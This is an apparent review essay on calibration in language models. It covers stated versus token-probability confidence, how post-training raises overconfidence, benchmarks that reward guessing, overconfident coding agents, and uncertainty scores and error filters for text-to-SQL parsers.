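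Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "85%" or "very high". Users can get it even from commercial models whose owners don't reveal token probabilities. But the model generates it token by token, like any other text, and nothing in the softmax formula makes it match the probabilities behind the answer. Models also round their confidence, as people do. Michael and colleagues found that six chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases on one set of questions, so many right and wrong answers had the same stated confidence.

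### Why pretraining can leave a model calibrated

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the same loss that made image classifiers overconfident. Those classifiers were trained on the same photographs hundreds of times, but a language model is typically trained on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. It has less opportunity to memorize, so its training loss stays closer to its loss on new text, where overconfidence increases the loss.

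This explains calibration for single tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to the meaning of whole answers. They group answers that mean the same thing and define confidence as the total probability of the most likely meaning. They estimate it by sampling 50 answers and measuring the share that agree with the most common one, which is known as self-consistency.

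Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its likeliest meaning, and let $a$ be 1 if that meaning is right and 0 if it is wrong. Now multiply the probability of every answer with that meaning by $e^{\tau}$, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The loss on this question changes by

$$-\tau a + \log\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\bigr).$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this expression is $c - a$. Averaged over all questions with confidence $c$, the slope is $c$ minus the accuracy on those questions. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive, and making $\tau$ slightly negative lowers the average loss. If it is underconfident, making $\tau$ slightly positive lowers the loss. The slope is zero only if the model is calibrated, and then changing $\tau$ cannot lower the average loss. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence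 to 60% would cut the average loss by about 0.023 per question.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement exists. The rest of their argument is a conjecture with partial proofs. They assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn. An improvement of this kind is easy only if the network can tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much less so for a mathematics problem that needs several lines of working.

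This mostly held in more than 650 tests, which covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated in nearly every test when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Their calibration error did not depend on their accuracy. When they reasoned step by step, they became underconfident on mathematics. On school word problems, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but many of the samples gave a different one.

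Nakkiran and colleagues also attached a small add-on to base models from the Qwen2.5 family and trained it to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. The models that learned this well were better calibrated, as expected under the conjecture.

### A calibrated model can still invent facts

Good calibration does not stop a base model from producing falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that it makes some of them unavoidable. They consider facts without any pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More exactly,

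$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \text{small terms},$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. The share $s$ matters because it estimates how many facts the training text has left out altogether. Alan Turing used the same idea to estimate the chance of meeting something new: if many of the species in a sample turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all.

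The bound allows a model with a large $\delta$ to have a low error rate. For example, a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise writes "I don't know" never invents anything. But pretraining rewards models for fitting ordinary text, and this program fits it very poorly.

For an unknown birthday, though, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, so whichever date it writes has a very low score. Some of this signal can remain after post-training. Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, without expressing doubt about any of them. Comparing the three replies would have revealed the uncertainty.

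### How post-training raises confidence

Rewards for right answers push token probabilities towards 1 even when the model has no new information. Suppose that, on the model's information, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Now replace it with a reward of 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model writes A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

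$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Training that got this far would leave the model fully confident in A and still wrong 40% of the time.

Training on people's preferences can have a similar effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites two explanations from earlier research. Reward models, which are networks trained to predict people's preferences, tend to favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. Optimizing for preferences can also leave alternative answers, including correct ones, with little probability.

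Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to separate these stages: the base model, one that had trained on example responses, again with cross-entropy, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Only the third was badly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, though the comparison covers a single model lineage. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show the same change. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

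Another possible cause is the chat template, the fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models in three conditions on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They computed ECE from the token probabilities of all four options.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat template | Post-trained, chat template |
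|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training alone raised the average ECE from 0.062 to 0.193 and accuracy by 3.7 points. The chat template raised ECE by another 0.027 and accuracy by 1.1 points, so it accounts for only a small part of the total increase in ECE. The increases ranged from 0.02 for the larger Llama to 0.32 for the smaller Gemma, so knowing that a model has been post-trained is little help in predicting how overconfident it will be.

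Asking the model directly did not avoid the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be right. With P(True), the average ECE was 0.10 for the base models and 0.29 for the post-trained models in chat format. With stated percentages, the averages were 0.39 and 0.61 respectively. These figures are high partly because three of every four options were wrong, so a calibrated model's confidence would have averaged 25%.

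Stated confidence did better in other studies. Michael and colleagues found that it had a somewhat lower ECE than token probability in most cases they tested with GPT-4o and two Llama models. But they measured confidence only in the answer the model chose, and the models reasoned in writing first, which inflates token probability. Which of the three scores is best therefore depends on whether someone wants to check the model's own choice or compare several candidate answers.

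### Higher confidence in the assistant's answers

Post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears in the assistant's message than when it appears in the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They asked the same six models how likely a proposed answer to a question was to be right, placing the answer in either the assistant's message or the user's and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. On average, confidence was higher for the assistant's answers by 15.8 percentage points when measured with P(True), 18.1 points with stated percentages and 26.8 points with phrases such as "somewhat high".

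When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the effect was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 points for the larger Llama. "Ownership" is a loose term here, because the models didn't choose the answers. The researchers supplied all four options, including the wrong ones, so the bias comes from where the answer appears in the conversation.

A possible remedy, then, is to copy the model's answer into a user message and ask for a confidence score. This needs no retraining, and anyone with a chatbot can try it. It lowered ECE by 0.10 on average with P(True), by 0.18 with stated percentages and by 0.26 with phrases. However, most of the options were wrong and confidence was too high, so any general lowering of the scores would have reduced ECE. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the new scores identify wrong answers any better.

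### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, an answer with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a response containing invented facts.

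Suppose two models have both learned the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one guesses on the remaining 40 and the other declines to answer them, the first will score about 64 and the second 60. Developers who choose between models by such scores will pick the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and to take off $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected score of

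$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above 0 exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer costs 1 point, and the scores in the example become 28 for the guesser and 60 for the other model. At $t = 0.9$ a wrong answer costs 9 points. Stating the target matters, because a model can't know how cautious to be if the penalty is hidden.

The proof identifies the best strategy under each scoring rule, but it doesn't measure how much of today's overconfidence comes from tests. Measuring that would take an experiment that trains similar models under different rules. Guessing is also a different fault from giving an inflated confidence score. A model that always answers could still attach an accurate score, such as 10%, to its guesses, but right-or-wrong tests don't reward it for doing so.

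*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the AI-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, does penalize wrong answers. It asks factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer doesn't lower the score, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. This matches a confidence target of 0.5. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined.

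In late 2026 these rates differ widely between leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. On an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%, meaning it rarely declined a question it couldn't answer, while its successor GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% and slightly higher accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Higher accuracy does not make a model guess less often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly 70% of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. That score and its hallucination rate together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon is the safer source for a user who can't check the answers, even though it answers fewer questions correctly. The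 hallucination rate alone would be a poor guide, because a model could reduce it to 0 by declining every question.

### Too sure on hard questions, too unsure on easy ones

Whether a model is overconfident also depends on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to eleven models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for a stated confidence with each answer. They had registered their plan in advance. Across all the questions, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The averages over the eleven models for four of the sets show how much that gap hides:

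| Questions | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logic problems from the law school entrance test | 58.6% | 84.0% |
| True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% |
| Reading comprehension from the SAT | 94.4% | 82.0% |
| Science trivia | 96.2% | 91.0% |

Psychologists have long known about this hard-easy effect in people. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. The constant score in the ten-answer example was an extreme case, too low for the easy questions and too high for the hard ones.

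The four sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty alone. Each question gives the model an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model estimates the age at death and states how likely its estimate is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability. For a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

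Models that reason at length before answering did much better. Their stated confidence correlated with the actual probability at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary chat models. When the best achievable probability fell by 10 points, overconfidence grew by an average of 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the chat models. For Claude Haiku 3 it grew by almost exactly 10 points, so the model's stated confidence hardly responded to the margin.

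Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. A language-model judge found strong signs of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none of those from the two Claude Sonnet models. The hard-easy effect persisted in the responses without such signs.

Confidence is also hard to compare between models. On the logic problems, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 86% and its accuracy was 36%, while the reasoning model o3 had an average stated confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 97%. An engineer who took each answer from the more confident model would often have chosen the wrong model.

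ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, looked for such weaknesses in 15 models with 200 new four-option questions, which they have kept private. There were 50 questions each on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability.

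Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875 on such a test. Five of the 15 models did worse. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Most of Flash-Lite's stated confidences were near 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and wording questions. It was one of Google's newest models in the comparison but did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

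A single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models, but an accuracy of only 70.5%, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's actual percentages improved on this by 0.103 and Gemini's by only 0.040. One volunteer can't represent people in general, but the comparison shows that a model with high accuracy can get a good Brier score even when its stated confidence adds little.

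### Coding agents that expect to succeed

The gap between confidence and accuracy can be far larger on long tasks. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. After an agent wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code), a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the patch worked. The second agent could read the code but not run it. A patch counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

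The researchers also asked for estimates before the attempt, based only on the task description and the original code. In another variant, they told the second agent to look for bugs in the finished patch before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted from the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
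| Predicted after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC from the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All nine average predictions were far too high, and the errors were mostly overestimates. Across models and methods, 62% of predictions for failed patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of predictions for successful patches were below 30%.

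The low AUROCs are a more serious problem because recalibration can't repair them. After seeing the patch, the agents did little better than chance at telling good patches from bad ones. They did slightly better before the attempt, when they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts an agent from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it could not look up. The reviewing agent gave 82% after reading a tidy-looking patch that turned out to fail.

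Estimates requested during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate was 58% after a quarter of the steps, 37% after half and 17% after three quarters. But it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a falling estimate was no reason to stop the agent.

The search for bugs sometimes worked well. In one task, a reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success. Another reviewer, told to look for bugs, noticed that a different part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Across all tasks, the search reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

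GPT's ECE fell because the search for bugs lowered its estimates overall. They dropped by 11 points on successful patches and 12 points on failed ones, so the search did not help tell the two apart. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from scores to outcomes, brought the ECE of GPT's ordinary estimates down to 0.01 without any search. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected scores would mostly be close to 35%, much like the constant score in the ten-answer example. For Gemini and Claude, the search lowered estimates more on failed patches (by 18 and 16 points) than on successful ones (by 5 and 8 points). That would be a gain in discrimination, but neither difference is statistically significant.

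Bias toward their own work does not seem to explain the models' overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average confidence of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches above its own, 91% to 72%. Both models may have been responding to quality, since GPT's patches succeeded more often.

The study's 100 tasks are enough to show overconfidence but too few to rank the methods. The margin of error on a success rate of 35% is about 10 points either way, far less than the 38-point gap between GPT's predictions and its results. The AUROCs, however, are based on as few as 22 successes. For GPT's estimates from the patch, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so they could be no better than chance or moderately useful.

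## Why a semantic parser's own uncertainty misses its wrong queries

If a text-to-SQL parser misspells a column name or leaves a bracket open, the database rejects the query and the user gets an error message. But a well-formed query with the wrong filter runs normally and returns a plausible table. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases deceptive failures. Unlike the coding agents' patches, which had to pass hidden tests, a query written for a user can't be tested this way because nobody has the right answer to compare it with.

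Simple checks on the query itself add little. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 so rarely invented tables when answering questions from BIRD that checking for them hardly helped to rank its queries. The next simplest option is a parser-dependent uncertainty metric, a score computed from the parser itself, such as its output probability. It needs no second model, but it misses most errors in some tests. *Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that three parsers' own scores caught only 15% to 36% of their wrong queries.

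### How often parsers are wrong

*Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best system on BIRD's public leaderboard was 82% accurate in August 2026. Large general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 can reach the mid-80s at a much higher cost, and people score 92.96%. Zhu and colleagues trained a single model past human-level accuracy using expert-verified examples.

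The databases in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* come from real businesses and often have more than 1,000 columns. The best score on the public leaderboard for its 547-question Snowflake version is 90.31%. An early agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview scored 23.58%.

Some of the remaining errors are in the tests rather than in the parser's queries. Alrashed and colleagues traced over two-thirds of apparent parser failures on three test sets, including Spider and BIRD, to flawed reference answers. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports that experts found mistakes in more than half of the Spider 2.0 questions they examined, as in BIRD. If flawed reference answers accounted for two-thirds of the failures of a parser that scored 82%, it would make about 6 real errors in every 100 questions instead of 18.

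Newer questions give a similar impression. *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent that could try out queries before answering. It was right on 77.26% of 796 BIRD questions, but on 97.4% of 227 new questions about databases published after its training cutoff. Even at 6 errors per 100, though, an organization that asks 10,000 questions a day, the volume in the paper's cost estimate, would get 600 wrong tables daily that would look like the 9,400 correct ones.

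### Scores computed from the parser itself

Suppose a parser writes a query of $L$ tokens and gives them the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_L$. The product is the probability of that exact query, and the mean is the probability of a typical token:

$$\text{product} = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p_l, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l$$

Some researchers instead average the logarithms $\log p_l$. This divides the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens, so a query no longer gets a low score merely for being long.

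One wrong token is enough to spoil a query, which is the argument for scoring it by its weakest token:

$$\text{weakest token} = \min_{l}\; p_l$$

Entropy also takes account of the tokens that the parser didn't choose. At position $l$, let $p_{l,v}$ be the probability of each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The maximum token entropy is

$$\max_{l}\; H_l, \qquad H_l = -\sum_{v} p_{l,v}\log p_{l,v}.$$

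$H_l$ is 0 if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and one other token has the rest, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If 100 other tokens share the rest equally, it is 3.0. Higher values mean more uncertainty, so a system that uses this metric withholds queries above a threshold.

The last metric uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random units in a network. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends. If they leave it on and run the parser $T$ times on the same question and query, each pass gives a slightly different score $s_t$, and the variance of the scores measures how unstable the parser's judgement is:

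$$\text{spread} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(s_t - \bar{s})^2, \qquad \bar{s} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t$$

*Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Dong, Quirk and Lapata, 2018) used this spread as one of several signals. It combined features of the parser and the input into a single confidence score, so it already used more than the parser's own output probability.

### One question, three queries

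Take a question about the flight table from Spider: "Which flights from Los Angeles cost less than $300?" A correct query is

```
SELECT flno FROM flight
WHERE origin = "Los Angeles" AND price < 300
```

Counting "Los Angeles" as one token, this query has 12. The probabilities below are invented, but each case can easily arise.

In case A, the parser outputs `destination` instead of `origin`. It gives `destination` a probability of 0.90 and `origin` 0.10. Each of the other 11 tokens has a probability of 0.99.

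In case B, the parser writes the correct query. The two conditions can come in either order, so after `WHERE` it gives `origin` a probability of 0.50, `price` 0.49 and `destination` 0.01. The other 11 tokens again have 0.99 each.

In case C, the database keeps city names in a separate table of airports. The correct query has to join the tables and takes 60 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99.

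| | Right? | Product | Mean | Weakest token | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong column | no | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| B: two possible orders | yes | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| C: long query | yes | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

The product is highest for A, the wrong query, and a threshold of 0.8 would accept it while blocking both correct queries. C scores low because it is long. At 0.99 per token, the product is 0.89 for 12 tokens and 0.55 for 60, although the parser is just as certain at each step.

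The mean fixes the problem with C but barely reflects the doubtful column name in A, which is one of 12 tokens and lowers the mean only from 0.99 to 0.98. In a 60-token query, it would lower the mean by less than 0.002.

The lowest token probability and the maximum entropy do pick out the doubtful column in A, but both indicate far more uncertainty in B, where either order would have given the right table. Token probabilities alone don't separate uncertainty about what the question means, as in A, from uncertainty about how to write the query, as in B.

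Dropout has the same weakness. Suppose five passes give query A, which is wrong, products of 0.80, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.82, and give query B, which is right, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. The variance is 0.00008 for A and 0.005 for B. If training has made the parser strongly favor `destination`, switching off a few units won't change that.

### Parsers without a probability for the whole query

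Some parsers don't provide a probability to use in this way. SmBoP (Rubin and Berant, 2021) builds a query from the bottom up. At each step it scores fragments, keeps the best ones and joins them into larger fragments. The scores rank candidates within a step but don't define a probability distribution over whole queries. The final score isn't the product of one chain of choices, so the formulas above don't apply to it directly.

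Memon and colleagues' LuthorSQL, a model with 7 billion parameters, doesn't write its query token by token either. It fills in a plan with slots for columns, filters, sorting and so on, all in one pass, and a program then turns the plan into SQL. The score of a plan is the sum of the log-probabilities of its choices:

$$\text{score}(\text{plan}) = \sum_{d\,\in\,\text{plan}} \log P(d \mid \text{question, database})$$

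This avoids the problem with keywords, because the program writes them instead of the model. But the model scores each slot separately, so the sum of the scores cannot show whether the choices make sense together. For that reason, Memon and colleagues trained a separate validator to check the finished query.

A more practical obstacle is that the owners of commercial models may reveal only some token probabilities or none. Another arises when an agent explores the database and reasons in writing before it answers. Once the agent has chosen `destination` in its notes, the probability of that column name in the query is close to 1, as with the letter C in Michael and colleagues' multiple-choice example.

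Memorization can also distort the scores. When Memon and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 for queries without showing it the database's structure, it reproduced word for word 48% to 92% of the reference queries in three public collections. A model is likely to give a memorized query high token probabilities, so its uncertainty on a public test may be a poor guide to its uncertainty on a company's private database.

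### Dialogue parsers are better calibrated than SQL parsers

Semantic parsers are not all badly calibrated. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme trained several sizes of T5 and BART, two language models that read the whole input before writing, and compared the resulting parsers on two kinds of task. In task-oriented dialogue, a user asks a digital assistant something like "Do I have anything going on tonight?", and the parser writes a small program that searches the calendar. The other task was text-to-SQL, with single questions from Spider and conversations from a related collection, CoSQL.

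The dialogue parsers were fairly well calibrated, but the SQL parsers were all substantially overconfident. For T5-small, ECE was 1.27 percentage points on the dialogue collection SMCalFlow and 7.64 on the SQL collection Spider. These figures compare the model's confidence in each next token with its accuracy, given the correct beginning of the program. Most tokens in a query are easy, so an average gap of almost 8 points is large.

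The amount of training data explains little of the difference. SMCalFlow has 108,753 training examples and Spider has 7,794. When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme retrained T5-small on 7,794 SMCalFlow examples, its ECE rose to 2.40, still less than a third of its ECE on Spider.

Unfamiliar questions offer a better clue. The researchers trained a small language model on the questions in each collection and measured how unusual a new question was by how well the model predicted it. On SMCalFlow, the parsers' accuracy and confidence fell at similar rates as questions became more unusual. On Spider, accuracy fell slightly while confidence rose. The results may differ because a dialogue parser always uses the same set of functions, whereas an SQL parser has to use the table and column names of whichever database it is given.

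Calibration was also worse on harder queries. T5-large's expected calibration error was roughly twice as high on Spider's "extra hard" queries as on the easy ones, because confidence fell less than accuracy.

The weakest-token score also helped find errors on dialogue. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme marked a request from SMCalFlow as hard if any of three parsers gave its weakest token a probability below 0.86. T5-large parsed 96.3% of the other requests correctly but only 60.3% of the hard ones. A system could run the easy requests and ask the user to confirm the hard ones.

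Part of the SQL parsers' overconfidence comes from strict scoring. Under exact match, a query fails if it has single quotation marks where the reference has double ones. Some errors come from ambiguous questions. For the request "list the number of different series names and contents" in a table of television channels, BART-large wrote a query that counted the names and listed the contents, while the reference query counted both.

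Test-suite execution is a fairer standard. It runs the parser's query and the reference query on several databases with the same tables and columns but different contents, and the results must match on every database. This catches many wrong queries that match the reference's results on one database by luck. T5-base looked less overconfident under this standard than under exact match, though its confidence was still too high at every level.

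That comparison covers only one model and leaves some doubt about the contrast between the two tasks. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme couldn't run the programs in the dialogue datasets, so they could score them only by exact match. If SQL offers more ways to write the same thing, exact match will exaggerate the difference. But scoring can't be the whole explanation, because T5-base remained overconfident under the fairer standard.

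### Filters that withhold the right queries too

A poorly calibrated score can still work as a filter if it separates correct queries from wrong ones well. In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) tested this with five models: T5-large, T5-3B, two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and DAIL-SQL, a method that shows GPT-4 five similar questions with their queries. They retrained all the weights of one Llama version and trained only a small add-on, known as LoRA, for the other.

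The uncertainty score for T5 and Llama was the maximum token entropy. DAIL-SQL used GPT-4, whose probabilities for the whole vocabulary weren't available, so its score was the average log-probability of the generated tokens.

Three of the four tests used PAUQ, a cleaned version of Spider in which 231 queries return nothing, down from 1,665, so a wrong query is less likely to match an empty result by accident. In the first of these tests, all the databases were new to the model. In the second, the databases were familiar, but the queries combined known pieces of SQL into new structures. In the third, the queries were longer than those in the training data. The fourth test used EHRSQL, a collection of questions about hospital records. The database cannot answer some of these questions, so any query the parser writes for them is wrong.

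Somov and Tutubalina fitted filters on part of each test set and evaluated them on the rest. They compared a simple threshold, logistic regression and a Gaussian mixture. The mixture treats the uncertainty scores as coming from two overlapping bell curves, one for right queries and one for wrong ones. It withholds a new query if the query's score is more likely to have come from the curve for wrong ones.

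The Gaussian mixture lost the fewest right queries on average. Each table cell gives the number of right answers per 100 questions without and with the filter, then the share of wrong queries the filter caught.

| Model | New databases | New query structures | Longer queries | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 63 → 42 (80%) | 69 → 23 (62%) | 24 → 4 (83%) | 69 → 65 (71%) |
| T5-3B | 71 → 27 (82%) | 74 → 40 (61%) | 28 → 11 (85%) | 71 → 63 (92%) |
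| DAIL-SQL (GPT-4) | 77 → 19 (98%) | 86 → 1 (87%) | 66 → 3 (85%) | 54 → 44 (79%) |
| Llama 3, LoRA | 72 → 34 (66%) | 67 → 0 (96%) | 30 → 3 (93%) | 64 → 24 (55%) |
| Llama 3, fully retrained | 73 → 28 (76%) | 70 → 17 (91%) | 36 → 2 (88%) | 64 → 51 (69%) |

The filter caught 80% of wrong queries on average, but it also withheld more than half of the right ones. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the models answered 61 of 100 questions correctly and 39 incorrectly. With the filter, users would see about 25 right answers and 7 wrong ones, and the system would decline the other 68 questions. The error rate among the answers shown would fall from 39% to about 23%.

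These figures depend on what Somov and Tutubalina mean by "false discovery rate", their measure of lost queries. Their text gives the usual definition, the share of withheld queries that were right. But in their tables they subtract it from accuracy to get the share of right answers that remain, which works only if the rate is a share of all questions. The results for Llama with LoRA on new query structures also suggest this reading, since the false discovery rate equals the accuracy, 67.3%, and no right answers remain.

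For T5-large on new databases, the rate is 21.8% of all questions, or about 22 right answers lost per 100 questions. If the rate were a share of withheld queries instead, only 8 would be lost, and the filter would look far better.

On the first reading, the filter did worse than random selection in 6 of the 20 combinations, because it withheld a larger share of the correct queries than of the wrong ones. For DAIL-SQL on new query structures, it withheld 98% of the correct queries and 87% of the wrong ones.

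The score is not the only cause of that result. A simple threshold on the same scores kept 46 of DAIL-SQL's 86 right answers and still caught 73% of the wrong queries. Results also varied between training runs. T5-large kept 23 right answers per 100 questions on new structures, with a standard deviation of 24. The table is better evidence that filtering is unreliable under distribution shift than that any one model is better suited to it.

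Platt scaling and isotonic regression, two ways of fitting confidence scores to outcomes, made the scores more accurate on average, but the models were still miscalibrated on the three PAUQ tests. Somov and Tutubalina also found no clear relation between the filter's confidence in T5's wrong queries and the complexity of those queries, as measured by their length or the number of tables and columns in them.

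### Why unanswerable questions are easier to catch

The filter worked best on the hospital records. With T5-3B, it caught 92% of the errors and rejected only about 9 right answers per 100 questions. By the same arithmetic, the error rate among the answers shown would fall from 29% to about 4%.

Somov and Tutubalina found that the filter there was generally more likely to catch a query written for an unanswerable question than a wrong query for an answerable one. With T5-3B, the best-calibrated model in their comparison, the filter was also good at catching wrong queries for answerable questions.

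The entropy formula suggests why. If someone asks for patients' favourite foods and the database has no such column, the parser may spread its probability over several unsuitable columns. With five equally likely columns, the entropy is 1.61. For an answerable question about when patients left the hospital, a parser might confuse the discharge date with the admission date, a plausible mistake because both are dates in the same table. If it gives the wrong date a probability of 0.95, the entropy is only 0.20, so the wrong query looks safe.

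This explanation fits the results but doesn't fully account for them. In the hospital test, the tables and query types were also familiar, and the models were better calibrated than on PAUQ. These differences may explain the low loss of right queries as much as the unanswerable questions do. A company that uses a parser on a new database should expect results closer to the first column of the table than to the last.

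### Scoring only the tokens that matter

If trivial tokens drown out the doubtful ones, an obvious remedy is to leave them out. Entezari Maleki and colleagues built a score called SQL-Aware Confidence that does this and also deals with equivalent queries. It works in several steps:

1. It drops tokens that don't affect the result, such as extra spaces, redundant brackets and optional keywords.
2. It adds up the probabilities of different spellings, such as `select` and `SELECT`, and of synonyms, such as `!=` and `<>`.
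3. Where the order of columns or conditions makes no difference, it adjusts the probabilities to allow for the alternative orders.
4. It multiplies or averages the remaining probabilities.

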